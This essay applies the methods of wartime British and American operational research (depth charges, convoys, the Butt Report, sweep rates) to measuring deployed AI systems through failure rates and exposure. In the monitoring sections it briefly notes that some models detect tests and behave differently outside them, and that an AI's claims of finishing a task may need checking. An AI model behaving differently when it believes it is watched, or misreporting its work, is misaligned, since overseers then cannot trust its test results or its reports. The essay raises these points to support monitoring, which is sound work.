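# Measuring how AI systems behave in use, with the methods of wartime operational research

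## Wartime operational research and the measurement of AI in use

Operational research (called operations research in the United States) is the scientific study of operations while they are under way, done to give the people in charge a quantitative basis for their decisions. It began in Britain just before the Second World War, when scientists who had developed radar began studying how the Royal Air Force (RAF) could best use it. By the end of the war, every RAF command had its own operational research section.

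Developers of artificial intelligence have a similar problem. They test a model and release it, and then people use it for purposes and in settings that no test covered. How often it fails there and what would make it fail less are questions about use, a kind of question that wartime analysts had methods for answering. Few writers on AI explicitly compare this problem to wartime operational research, so the comparison needs an argument.

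### From radar to the U-boat war

According to *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026), fighters in the RAF's 1934 air defense exercise intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft. The Air Ministry then formed a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard, and the committee backed a proposal to detect aircraft by radio. By July 1935 Robert Watson-Watt's team could already detect aircraft about 40 miles away, but it was still unclear how fighter squadrons should use the information.

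At Tizard's urging, a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began trials at Biggin Hill in 1936 to work out how ground controllers should steer fighters toward a moving target. Cortes writes that by the end of that year the RAF was confident of intercepting 90 percent of daylight raids if the attackers held a constant altitude. This figure is not directly comparable with the two in five of 1934, because real bombers could climb and dive. Still, the technique was good enough that Fighter Command adopted it throughout.

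A second line of work began at Bawdsey, the radar scientists' headquarters on the Suffolk coast. The early stations measured an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but measured direction so badly that a single station could misplace the aircraft by as much as 20 miles. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), a team under E. C. Williams found that the best basic remedy was to ignore direction and locate the aircraft where the distances from two stations crossed. The team also found that RAF personnel with six months of daily practice operated the sets better than the scientists did. A. P. Rowe, the station's superintendent, appears to have supplied the name "operational research" around the time of the 1938 air exercises. He meant it to contrast with developmental research, according to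 Surfing Complexity's *OR, DevOps, and LFI* (2022), a blog post on running software.

When war broke out in September 1939, the Bawdsey analysts were already at Fighter Command's headquarters. Their section had more than sixty scientific staff by 1943. Its early members included several botanists, and a mineralogist who became an expert on aligning aircraft guns.

The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had sat on Tizard's committee, took the approach to other services. In 1940 the general in charge of Anti-Aircraft Command made Blackett his scientific adviser, when gunners had to rely on radar to fire at bombers they could not see in the dark. Blackett recruited physiologists, mathematicians and surveyors as well as physicists, and the team spent much of its time on gun sites during the raids on London. In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that hunted German submarines,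 and in January 1942 he became director of naval operational research at the Admiralty.

In a 1941 note, reprinted in the Air Ministry history, Blackett explained why scientists should work beside an operations room. It held the signals, track charts and combat reports, which secrecy kept from the laboratories. With those records, a scientist could analyze disputes about tactics numerically and help commanders avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". Blackett also observed that new devices inevitably enter service "relatively untested", and concluded that their first few months of use should count as an extension of their trials. He was writing about weapons, but his point also applies to newly released AI models.

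The US Navy copied the British arrangement almost exactly, according to HistoryNet. Captain Wilder Baker, who ran the Atlantic Fleet's new antisubmarine unit, had spent two months in Britain and met Blackett there. In March 1942 Baker asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assemble a similar team. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report 1 DEC 45* (1945) records that the team started work in April. By 1944 it had taken on so many problems besides submarines that the Navy dropped "Anti-Submarine Warfare" from its title. CNA, the research organization descended from the group, counts 43 analysts in 15 commands by the end of the war.

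### The working cycle

After the war, Morse and the chemist George Kimball wrote up the group's methods, first in a classified volume and then in a public one, *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951). In the public volume, they define the subject as a scientific method of giving executive departments "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". An executive is anyone who runs an operation, such as a general or the vice-president of a company. The analyst supplies the numbers, and the executive considers them along with non-quantitative matters such as morale and politics before deciding.

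Morse and Kimball distinguish operations research from engineering by who receives the advice. An engineer advises the builder of equipment, while an operations research worker advises its user. Advice to the user can be easy to follow. For example, an analyst who saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits cleared the line by turning one of the two rinsing tubs into a third washing tub. Morse and Kimball had little patience for the "gadgeteer", whose answer to every problem is more equipment.

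Blackett's note and Morse and Kimball's book describe the work in slightly different terms. Put together, they give a cycle of six steps.

1. Collect the records of many past operations of one kind, such as six months of air attacks on submarines. Blackett thought this step alone enormously important, because staffs often did not know what they were achieving.
2. Choose a measure of effectiveness, the number by which to judge how well the operation achieves its purpose. If two reasonable measures favor different courses of action, the analyst reports both and the executive chooses.
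3. Compare the operational rate, which is the rate of success or failure in actual use, with the theoretical rate, which the equipment would reach under ideal conditions. Morse and Kimball worked in factors of about three, which they called hemibels. If the two rates lay within one hemibel of each other, they expected little from improving the details.
4. Find the cause of any larger gap. Sorting the records by crew, equipment and tactics may show which of them moves the rate, and experiments or laboratory measurements may explain why.
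5. Change the practice, by small amounts at first, until the direction of the effect is clear.
6. Measure again, to see whether the prediction held.

The cycle worked best, Morse and Kimball wrote, where the individual operations were "numerous, simple, and roughly similar". Bombing raids on one type of target met that description, unlike a classical battle between fleets. They also warned that most operational records come from uncontrolled conditions, so naive statistics can lead to serious errors. In addition, once crews settle on a tactic that works, they stop varying it, and their reports then contain little information about any radically different tactic. Morse and Kimball thought that asking veterans was no substitute, because people remember the exciting case and forget the others.

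Wartime operational researchers accepted imprecise figures for two reasons. Decisions could not wait, so a quick analysis of incomplete data was often worth more than a thorough one that arrived late. A first study of an operation also usually found improvements by factors of three or ten, which are large enough to show up in crude figures. Smaller differences need more precise measurement, as when someone is choosing between two versions of a chatbot whose error rates differ by a tenth.

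### What it means to deploy an AI model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Deploying a model means putting it into use. Most people use a model through a product rather than directly. The company behind the product has written standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's words. It may also have connected the model to tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, and added filters on what goes in and out. People usually call the whole assembly an AI system.

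One model can run inside thousands of systems at once, answering bank customers' questions in one and editing and running a programmer's code in another. The instructions, tools and users all differ, so the failure rate may differ too, even though the model is identical. The model can also give different answers to the same request on two occasions. Developers often replace a model within months, leaving an analyst with records of a model that fewer and fewer people use.

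Developers rely heavily on pre-deployment benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tasks. Using the same tasks for every model makes comparison easy, but the tasks leave out most of what varies between products. Post-deployment evaluation measures a system's behavior and effects after people have begun to use it. It includes real users and tools but lacks the control that makes benchmark scores comparable.

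### Why monitoring is wanted, and how immature it is

The fullest official account of the subject is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It gives three reasons for measuring AI systems after deployment. Operators need to confirm that a system works reliably under real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, which arise because models vary in their answers and inputs keep changing, and to notice unexpected consequences when an organization brings a system into a new setting. According to the report, tests before release remain useful, and findings from the field should be used to improve them. But those tests mostly take place in controlled environments, and some models can detect a test, so they may behave differently outside it.

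There is also a theoretical case for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. In support of this model, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in June. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

The methods for monitoring AI in use are much less developed than the reasons for doing it. Rao and colleagues cataloged what practitioners find difficult, drawing on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The catalog contains no measurement of how well any monitoring method works. Practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools, and one participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

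Rao and colleagues sort the difficulties by type of monitoring, but they can also be sorted by the steps of the wartime cycle, and they occur at nearly every one. Records are hard to collect because logs are scattered across many machines and several companies, and because they may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. The participant's complaint concerns the choice of measure. Comparison is hard because operators have no settled baselines and often no reliable set of correct answers for checking a model's output. Causes are hard to find when the company running a product and the model's developer cannot see inside each other's systems. Measuring again is hard because vendors release new versions so quickly that the second measurement may be of a different version.

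A deeper problem is how to determine the best possible result for an AI system. A wartime analyst could calculate how much ocean a patrol aircraft should search in an hour from its speed and the distance at which its crew could see a submarine, but no comparable calculation exists for how often a language model should give sound legal advice. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that testing in aeronautics confirms that a system behaves as a well-understood theory requires, while in AI, testing and monitoring substitute for the theory. If that is right, an analyst of AI must find the best possible result by experiment, perhaps from a controlled test or from the best result that any group of users achieves.

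Other accounts agree that the field is young. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends field testing, in which researchers observe people using a system in realistic but protected conditions, and calls its use in AI evaluation relatively nascent. In November 2026 a bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among areas for future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the bulletin's term for the systems in question.)

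AI monitoring has a closer predecessor than wartime operational research. Rao and colleagues trace it to DevOps, a practice that software developers had largely settled on by 2008, in which automated tests and monitoring accompany a program throughout its life. Surfing Complexity compares DevOps with operational research. The link between the analysts of 1941 and the people who now study records of AI use rests on the similarity between their work, which is incomplete. Conversations with AI systems are far more numerous than air patrols ever were, but it is much less clear that they are "roughly similar", since one user may want a recipe and the next may want a contract reviewed.

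Even a large set of records may not support every conclusion drawn from it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines self-driving cars, whose safety claims increasingly rest on crash reports, mileage and counts of how often the automated system disengaged. Such data can be adequate for monitoring operations but inadequate for ranking one company's cars against another's, because operating conditions and reporting practices differ. The same caution applies to every kind of evidence about AI in use, from conversation logs to live experiments. Each kind raises the question of which wartime methods transfer, and what must be true of the records, the measure and the operation for them to do so.

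## Wartime records that changed how equipment was used

Early in the Second World War, analysts used combat records in three studies to settle long-running arguments about depth charges, convoys and guns on merchant ships. A fourth study, of night bombing, used photographs to show that most crews were missing their targets by miles. None of the four began with an experiment, so the numbers could have had causes other than those the analysts proposed. Some of the studies are much less open to this doubt than others.

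### Depth charges

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes underwater, at a preset depth or after a preset delay. It can sink a submarine without touching it, but according to the Air Ministry history, experiments suggested that the RAF's standard 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet. Crews could not adjust the depth during an attack, so they had to use the same setting for every submarine they met.

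For the first two years of the war, aircraft depth charges were usually set to explode at 100 to 150 feet. *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a post on the blog Naval Gazing, traces the 100-foot figure to how deep a U-boat would be when an aircraft attacked. The U-boat had been out of sight for about 50 seconds on average, and it dived at two feet per second.

The physicist E. J. Williams (not the E. C. Williams of Bawdsey) analyzed Coastal Command's attacks up to August 1941. About 1 percent had definitely sunk a U-boat, about 2.5 percent had probably sunk one, and another 15 percent had done some damage. Williams also found that in about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had disappeared less than 15 seconds earlier, so the crew knew where to aim. A boat that had been under for longer could have turned as well as dived, and its position became less certain with every second.

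Williams estimated that a U-boat that was still visible or had just submerged was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. If so, the 40 percent of attacks made on the first group accounted for almost 90 percent of the potential kills, but the charges were exploding far too deep to achieve them. The old setting suited the depth of the average U-boat, which crews had little chance of hitting whatever setting they used.

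Morse and Kimball give slightly different numbers. In their account, squadrons first reduced the depth setting of their charges from 150 feet to 50, as a compromise between "deep setters" and "shallow setters", and then argued for a year. Analysts calculated that a further change to 25 feet would at least triple an average attack's chance of success. The new doctrine required the 25-foot setting and barred attacks on submarines that had been submerged for more than half a minute. Within a few months, the effectiveness of attacks had more than doubled.

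That doubling is hard to interpret. If effectiveness here means successes per attack, the second instruction would have raised it even if the first had done nothing, because pilots had stopped making the attacks least likely to succeed. The squadrons also received a more powerful explosive, Torpex, in April 1942, while a firing device that worked at 25 feet didn't follow until July. A charge's chance of sinking a submarine grows with the cube of its lethal radius, so a 20 percent larger radius would raise that chance by about 75 percent. The Air Ministry history gives these figures as an illustration, not a measurement of Torpex, but they show that a better explosive could account for much of a doubling. Williams's section had pressed for both the new explosive and the new firing device, so it deserves more credit than the depth setting alone would justify.

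Over longer periods the gains look larger and are even harder to attribute to a particular cause. In 1941, 2 or 3 percent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, and in 1944 about 40 percent were. *Anti-Submarine Warfare* puts the rise at sevenfold but doesn't give a period. By 1944 crews also had a new low-level bombsight, although they sank more U-boats by judging the release by eye than by using the sight.

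### Convoys

A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together under the protection of warships. The purpose of a convoy was to get ships across the ocean, so the right measure of effectiveness was the percentage of ships lost. Larger convoys crowded the ports and were harder to maneuver, but they did better on this measure because U-boats sank about as many ships in an attack on a large convoy as in an attack on a small one. If an attack sinks five ships, a convoy of 20 loses a quarter of its ships and a convoy of 50 loses a tenth. Morse and Kimball observed that someone might "thoughtlessly conclude" from the similar number of sinkings per attack that large convoys would not help.

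The US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, the successor to Morse's wartime team, published the underlying figures in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*. They cover attacks in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942 by wolf packs, groups of U-boats that gathered around one convoy. The last column of the table below is the number of ships lost divided by the average convoy size.

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Average number of escorts | Ships lost per attack | Share of convoy lost |
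|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 64% |
| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14% |

Forty-two attacks is a small sample, and the Navy analysts conceded that the losses were too few for "unquestionable statistical significance". The table also leaves out convoys that escaped attack, and the advantage of large convoys might disappear if U-boats found them more easily. The analysts therefore counted losses among 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, whether or not a U-boat attacked them. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships each, and convoys of 50 to 69 ships lost 1.0, with nearly the same number of escorts. A ship in the larger convoys was therefore about a third as likely to be lost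 as a ship in the smaller ones.

There was also a physical explanation. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to the side, could cross only three or four columns of ships, so any columns beyond those gave the U-boat no extra targets. A large convoy was also not much easier to find than a small one. The analysts assumed that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships. Grouping *n* ships together divides the number of separate targets at sea by *n*, so the number of contacts falls by a factor of *n* to the power of two-thirds. Convoys of 64 ships would therefore lead to one-sixteenth as many contacts as the same ships sailing alone.

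The analysts also checked this theory against actual losses. They expected a typical convoy of 30 ships to have a tenth as many contacts with U-boats as ships sailing alone, half as many successful approaches per contact and twice as many sinkings per approach, which gives a tenth of the losses. In American waters in early 1942, 4 percent of ships in convoy and 20 percent of lone ships were lost each month, so the loss rate in convoy was a fifth of the rate for lone ships, twice the predicted fraction. To explain the difference, the analysts suggested that each U-boat that found a convoy had called in one more on average. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

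The number of escorts also mattered. Morse and Kimball sorted the attacks by *n*, now the number of U-boats in the pack, and *c*, the number of escorts, and found two approximate relations:

- merchant ships sunk per attack ∝ *n*/*c*
- U-boats sunk per attack ∝ *n* × *c*

Dividing the second by the first cancels out the size of the pack and gives the number of U-boats sunk for each merchant ship sunk, which is proportional to *c*². Doubling the escorts would halve the merchant losses and double the U-boat losses, so the Germans would lose four times as many U-boats for every ship they sank. This was a second argument for larger convoys, since each would have more escorts.

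The squared relation is much less secure than the result on convoy size. Morse and Kimball admitted that sorting the attacks by number of escorts had also partly sorted them by number of U-boats, so the losses fluctuated "rather widely". They also noted that the inverse relation failed when there was only one escort. The Navy's figures for 148 attacks fit it poorly too. Each U-boat in a pack sank 0.88 ships when there were 3.4 escorts on average, 0.75 when there were 6.7, and 0.34 when there were 11.1. If losses varied inversely with escorts, they should have fallen by about half between the first two groups, but they fell by only 15 percent. The Navy analysts instead drew a straight line through the three points, though they did not believe its implication that 16 escorts would give complete protection. More escorts did go with fewer losses, and the true effect may have been larger than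 the figures suggest, because commanders tended to send more escorts where the danger was greatest.

Even the percentage of ships lost was an incomplete measure, because a convoy also delays its ships. In a sample of American coastal shipping from June 1943, ships in convoy carried only 69 percent of the cargo they could have carried sailing independently. The Navy analysts calculated that, at the loss rates of early 1942, it would take six or seven months for ships in convoy to deliver more cargo in total than ships sailing independently.

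### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British fitted some ships with antiaircraft guns, which were expensive and in demand elsewhere. Merchant crews could get little training with the guns, and they shot down the attacker in only about 4 percent of attacks. The British argued for nearly a year over whether to keep installing them.

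Morse and Kimball explain that the 4 percent figure was the wrong measure of the guns' value. The guns were there to protect the ship, and a pilot under fire might aim badly and go home unharmed. The analysts therefore compared ships that fired with ships that did not. *Anti-Submarine Warfare* reports that in low-level attacks, aircraft sank 25 percent of the ships that held their fire and 10 percent of those that fired. Dive-bombing attacks gave similar results. The guns would pay for themselves if they cut the risk of sinking by more than half, and on these figures they cut it by 60 percent in low-level attacks.

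The comparison has a weakness that Morse and Kimball do not discuss. Some of the ships that did not fire had guns. A crew caught by surprise might have no time to shoot, and a pilot who surprised the ship would probably aim better anyway. Some of the difference between 25 and 10 percent may therefore be due to surprise. Comparing all ships with guns against all ships without them would have avoided this problem.

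The choice of measure was still right, and AI companies face a similar one. A company that filters requests to a chatbot can count the harmful requests it blocks or try to find out whether the filter reduces harm. As with the guns, the first is easier to measure but may be a poor guide to the second.

Records of use could also show that equipment was not worth its cost. Antitorpedo nets, which hung from booms along a ship's sides, could stop 85 percent of one type of German torpedo and 20 percent of another. The expected protection was 44 percent, allowing for the mix of torpedoes and the quarter of the hull that the nets left exposed. By the time of the review, 590 ships had nets. U-boats had torpedoed 25 of them, of which only ten were known to have had their nets out. Morse and Kimball estimated that the nets had saved between three and four ships and their cargoes, but fitting the nets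 had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth. The analysts recommended fitting no more nets.

### The Butt Report

In July 1941 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to attack railway centers in and around the Ruhr on moonlit nights. Its planners assumed the bombs would land an average of 600 yards from the aiming point. Crews had no precise navigational aids and mainly worked out their position from speed, heading and time. Some people in the Air Ministry and the War Cabinet were already skeptical, because reconnaissance photographs had shown that oil plants Bomber Command claimed to have put out of action were operating.

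Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's scientific adviser, asked the economist David Bensusan-Butt to check the crews' claims. Butt examined more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken on about 100 raids in June and July 1941 and compared the places they showed with the places the crews believed they had reached.

Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon. Of all the aircraft sent out, including those whose crews reported no attack, about one in five came within five miles. Five miles is nearly 15 times the aiming error the planners had assumed, and a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, so some of the aircraft Butt counted as successes must have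 bombed open country.

Butt's evidence had faults, several of which he pointed out himself. A banking aircraft could photograph the wrong place. Nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing, and for these he had to rely on where the navigator thought the aircraft was at the time. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, objected that the weather had been bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. They also came only from aircraft that returned, as did the data in Abraham Wald's study of damaged bombers. But the gap was so large that it is hard to see how these faults could have produced it. The navigators' logs also support his conclusion. Bomber Command's operational research section studied 178 flights from 1941 and found that on 61 percent of them the navigator never fixed the aircraft's position.

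The Butt Report came with no quick remedy, unlike the depth-charge study. Bomber Command set up its operational research section a month later, in September 1941, and crews began using Gee, a radio navigation aid, in March 1942. The section then compared the seven months before Gee with the first five months after it. The share of dispatched aircraft that reached the target area rose from 33 to 44 percent for German coastal towns, and from 23 to 29 percent for inland targets outside the Ruhr. Most of these targets lay beyond Gee's range, so it could help crews for only part of the journey. Some of the improvement may have had other causes, such as Bomber Command's attempts to concentrate its aircraft over the target.

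### How much credit the studies deserve

The problem of several things changing at once is much worse in the war against the U-boats. From August to December 1942, U-boats in contact with convoys torpedoed 1.75 ships a day when the convoy had no air cover, and 0.60 a day when it did. This comparison used days with and without cover from the same convoys, which faced packs of similar size. Air cover thus made nearly a threefold difference, as large as the gain analysts had predicted from resetting the depth charges. Meanwhile, the rate at which patrol aircraft found submarines rose and fell by a factor of about five as the British introduced new radar sets and the Germans built receivers to detect them. Codebreaking changed too. By July 1942 the Germans were reading 80 percent of the messages in the Allied convoy cipher, and for most of that year the Allies could not read the U-boats' messages.

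Analysts could correct for some of these influences. Between August 1942 and January 1943, slow eastbound convoys in the North Atlantic lost 4.6 percent of their ships and fast ones 1.3 percent, but among westbound convoys speed seemed to make little difference. The Navy analysts plotted the routes and found that westbound convoys had sailed 200 to 400 miles farther south, where they had less air cover. When the analysts compared only convoys on northerly routes, in both directions and over a slightly different period, slow convoys had lost an average of 1.9 ships per convoy and fast ones 1.3, a more believable effect of speed. Analysts can make this kind of correction only for influences that appear in their records.

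Morse and Kimball write that the authorities enlarged convoys because of the figures, that the gain was much greater than predicted, and that attacks on North Atlantic convoys became so unrewarding that the U-boats went elsewhere. The Air Ministry history instead attributes the German withdrawal of May 1943 to the growth of air power and a smaller increase in naval escorts. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, gives much the same explanation in his 2015 review of Coastal Command's campaign. Larger convoys each had more escorts, so the accounts partly overlap. But it is hard to credit any one study with so quick a reversal, since U-boats sank 108 ships in March 1943 and withdrew two months later.

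Walton concludes that operational research contributed significantly to defeating the U-boats, but that other factors were important, "if not decisive". That seems fair, although Walton deliberately says little about codebreaking and so cannot compare its contribution with that of operational research. Walton counts 289 U-boats sunk by aircraft, about 36 percent of German losses, so better air attacks can explain only part of the defeat.

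Most of the evidence for the value of operational research comes from the people who did it. Morse had led the American group, and he and Kimball chose their examples to illustrate their methods. The Air Ministry history relies mainly on accounts that the research sections wrote about themselves. Failed studies were less likely to appear in either book. The analysts' ideas were not always new. A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when aircraft attacked, and Coastal Command's own staff knew that these were the important targets. Williams's contribution was to measure how much the deep settings reduced the effectiveness of attacks.

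Of the four results, Butt's is the best supported, because it required no claim about causes. He had two records of the same flights, and they disagreed by miles. The case against deep depth charges is nearly as strong, because a charge that is lethal within 20 feet cannot sink a surfaced submarine from 100 feet below it, regardless of any changes in radar or codes. The size of the gain from the new setting remains uncertain, though. Two sets of records and a plausible mechanism support the finding on convoy size, but the squared relation for escorts fits only roughly. The gun study used the best measure of the four, though its comparison was perhaps the weakest. Butt's method is also the easiest to apply to AI. When an AI system reports that it has finished a task, an analyst can check the claim against a separate record of the result.

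## Turning records of use into rates that can be compared

The number of successes or failures depends partly on how many chances there were. A squadron that flies twice as many hours will usually sight more submarines, and a chatbot with twice as many users will usually make more mistakes. Before comparing two squadrons or two chatbots, an analyst has to divide each count by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the event could have occurred. Morse and Kimball devoted much of a chapter to choosing what to divide by, with the search for submarines from the air as their main example.

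### The sweep rate

Monthly sightings are a poor measure of how well aircrews search, because they rise with the hours flown. Sightings per hour are better, but they still depend on how many submarines there are and how large an area they occupy. Morse and Kimball corrected for all of this with the operational sweep rate:

operational sweep rate = (*C* × *A*) / (*T* × *N*)

*C* is the number of contacts, *A* the area in square miles, *T* the total hours of searching and *N* the probable number of submarines in the area. The result, in square miles per hour, is the area that an aircraft would have to search perfectly each hour to make the same number of contacts. In a made-up example, ten contacts in 1,000 hours, over 120,000 square miles containing four submarines, give a sweep rate of 300 square miles per hour.

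The theoretical sweep rate is simpler:

theoretical sweep rate = 2 × *R* × *v*

*R* is the distance at which the crew can detect a submarine on either side, and *v* is the aircraft's speed. A typical patrol plane flew at 150 knots, and its crew could see a surfaced U-boat about 10 miles away. In an hour it therefore swept a strip 20 miles wide and 150 miles long, or 3,000 square miles. In regions B and C, two of the three that Morse and Kimball describe, the operational rate was about a tenth of this.

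Sometimes the comparison showed little to fix. Submarines hunting enemy merchant ships had a theoretical sweep rate of 6,000 to 8,000 square miles per day, and in two patrol regions they came close to it. Better-trained lookouts or more reliable equipment would have improved their rate very little, although equipment with a longer range would have raised the theoretical rate.

Morse and Kimball used a unit called the hemibel, a factor of about three, which made a gap like the one in regions B and C easier to analyze. On this scale 3,000 is about seven hemibels and 300 is about five. Multiplying factors means adding their hemibels, so an analyst can explain a gap of two hemibels by finding two causes worth one each. The unit also suited the data, since intelligence could estimate *N* only to within a factor of about three.

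A change in U-boat tactics provided evidence for the first cause. In region B the sweep rate rose suddenly from April to May, and analysts later learned that the U-boats had begun an all-out attack, coming closer to shore and staying on the surface longer. After being attacked too often, they returned to more cautious tactics in June. Morse and Kimball concluded that at least one of the two missing hemibels arose because submarines were underwater, where the crews could not see them.

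Morse and Kimball attributed part of the other hemibel to the lookouts, who might fly for hundreds of hours without seeing anything. In similar work, spending 10 percent of operational time on practice had made crews two to four times as effective overall. This explanation is weaker than the first because nobody had tested whether changing the lookouts' training in these regions changed the sweep rate. For the Bay of Biscay, they divided a similar gap differently, attributing a factor of five to submergence and "perhaps" two to such things as tired lookouts.

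The closest equivalent in AI is a system that searches for something, such as a model that reviews code for bugs. Suppose the model reviews 100,000 lines for each of two companies and finds 30 bugs for each. If the first company's code contained 100 bugs and the second's contained 300, the model found 30 percent of the first company's bugs but only 10 percent of the second's. As with the U-boats, someone has to estimate the total number from another source, perhaps the bugs that programmers discover over the following year.

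For most AI systems, which are not searching for anything, the event of interest is a failure in a conversation or task. Hemibels then work only if the analyst applies them to failure rates. Success rates of 95 and 80 percent look similar, but the failure rates, 5 and 20 percent, differ by a factor of four, which is more than a hemibel. Measured by success rates, a system that succeeded in 40 percent of tasks would be within a hemibel of one that succeeded in all of them.

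### Region A and the missing denominator

In region A, the third of Morse and Kimball's regions, the sweep rate was consistently another hemibel lower, although aircraft flew many hours there. The U-boats were no warier than elsewhere. New squadrons were training in the region, but experienced squadrons did badly too. The analysts then sorted the flying hours by distance from shore. About three-quarters of the flying was in the zone nearest the coast and less than 1 percent was in the outermost zone, where an hour of patrol produced ten times as many sightings as near the coast.

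The planning staff had not seen these figures and knew only that most sightings were made close to shore. This was because nearly all the flying was done there. Morse and Kimball observed that the sightings alone might have persuaded the staff to move even more aircraft inshore.

Moving 2,000 hours a month to the outer zone would have roughly doubled the region's sightings if the U-boats had behaved as before. But once aircraft patrolled farther out, the submarines there became more cautious, and the outer zone's advantage over the inner one fell from a factor of ten to a factor of three. The change was still worthwhile, but the staff moved only some of the aircraft because there were other reasons to patrol near the coast.

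The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a chatbot makes 90 serious errors in 90,000 conversations about travel and 10 in 1,000 conversations about drug doses. The error rate is higher for drug doses, at 10 per thousand conversations compared with 1 per thousand for travel, but someone looking only at the raw counts could conclude that travel is the bigger problem.

Whether the count or the rate matters more depends on the decision. Aircraft commanders could choose where to fly, so they needed the rate. A chatbot's developer usually cannot choose what people ask. If the developer wants to remove as many errors as possible and each kind is equally easy to fix, the 90 travel errors come first. The rate is the better guide to which kinds of question need a warning, or whether the chatbot should answer them at all. Neither number measures how severe the errors are, which also matters.

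Combining the two kinds of conversation would also make the error rate depend on the mix of subjects. The combined rate is 1.1 per thousand. If conversations about drug doses grew from 1,000 to 10,000 while the number about travel stayed the same, the combined rate would rise to 1.9 per thousand, even though the chatbot was as reliable as before on both subjects.

An average can also hide a use in which a tool works very well. The magnetic airborne detector could find submerged submarines, but only from about 100 yards, and crews spent thousands of fruitless hours searching the North Atlantic with it. In the narrow Strait of Gibraltar, where U-boats were passing through underwater, it soon led to several contacts and at least two sinkings. The U-boats then stopped trying to get through for more than six months.

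When counts are small, a difference between rates may be due to chance, so it needs a further check. In an example from Morse and Kimball, the flying time per sighting rose over three months from 520 hours to 583 and then 667. The rise rested on only 17 sightings, and they calculated that chance could easily explain it. In the chatbot example, ten errors in 1,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 18 per thousand. The rate for travel is between about 0.8 and 1.2 per thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

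### What counts as exposure for AI

Developers often lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include this among the main obstacles to applying reliability engineering to AI. They write that operators rarely record exposure, "so counts are not rates", and suggest measuring exposure in miles, hours spent on tasks, or tool calls (when a model uses another program).

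The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose the old version of an AI agent fails 5 times in 100 tasks, using 10 tool calls per task, and the new version fails 10 times in 100 tasks, using 40 calls per task. The new version has twice as many failures per task but half as many per tool call. A customer who needs finished tasks should care about failures per task, provided the tasks are equally difficult. If customers gave the new version harder work because it was more capable, neither rate gives a fair comparison.

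A rate can also mislead when its numerator and denominator come from different sources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI systems, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is rising substantially faster, which would mean fewer incidents per use. But the incident index mixes actual harms with lawsuits and attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and the usage index mainly reflects consumer products, while the report is chiefly about businesses and AI agents. Businesses also have reason to keep failures quiet. The report calls its conclusion "directional but not definitive", which seems right, since the ratio could fall simply because failures were moving to places where fewer people disclose them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed failures, gives no failure rates because it samples disclosures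 rather than agent runs.

Even with correct denominators, two rates can come from different conditions. *Offensive Search*, a chapter of the US Navy's analysis of the antisubmarine war, compares patrols off the American East Coast in 1942. Crews searching by eye needed 660 flying hours per sighting, and crews using radar at night needed 161. U-boats there mostly surfaced at night, so this fourfold difference partly reflects the time of day. During the day, crews with radar needed 466 hours, a much smaller advantage. If a company gives a new model only to its most experienced customers, a lower failure rate may similarly reflect the customers rather than the model.

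Submarines could also be present without giving aircraft an opportunity to find them. In the waters off Morocco, the Navy analysts calculated how many contacts to expect from the hours flown and the number of U-boats in each zone. They expected 83 contacts within 200 miles of the aircraft's bases, but crews made 5. They expected 30 between 400 and 600 miles out, and crews made 10. The analysts thought this was probably because U-boats near the bases spent more time submerged. A count of all conversations with a chatbot may be misleading in the same way if only a few of them contain a request that the chatbot could fail on.

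### The Bay of Biscay

Most German submarines operating in the Atlantic crossed the Bay of Biscay when travelling to and from French ports. In 1942 the RAF began hunting them there in earnest. Both sides kept changing their equipment and tactics, so the campaign is a good test of whether a rate can show such changes as they happen.

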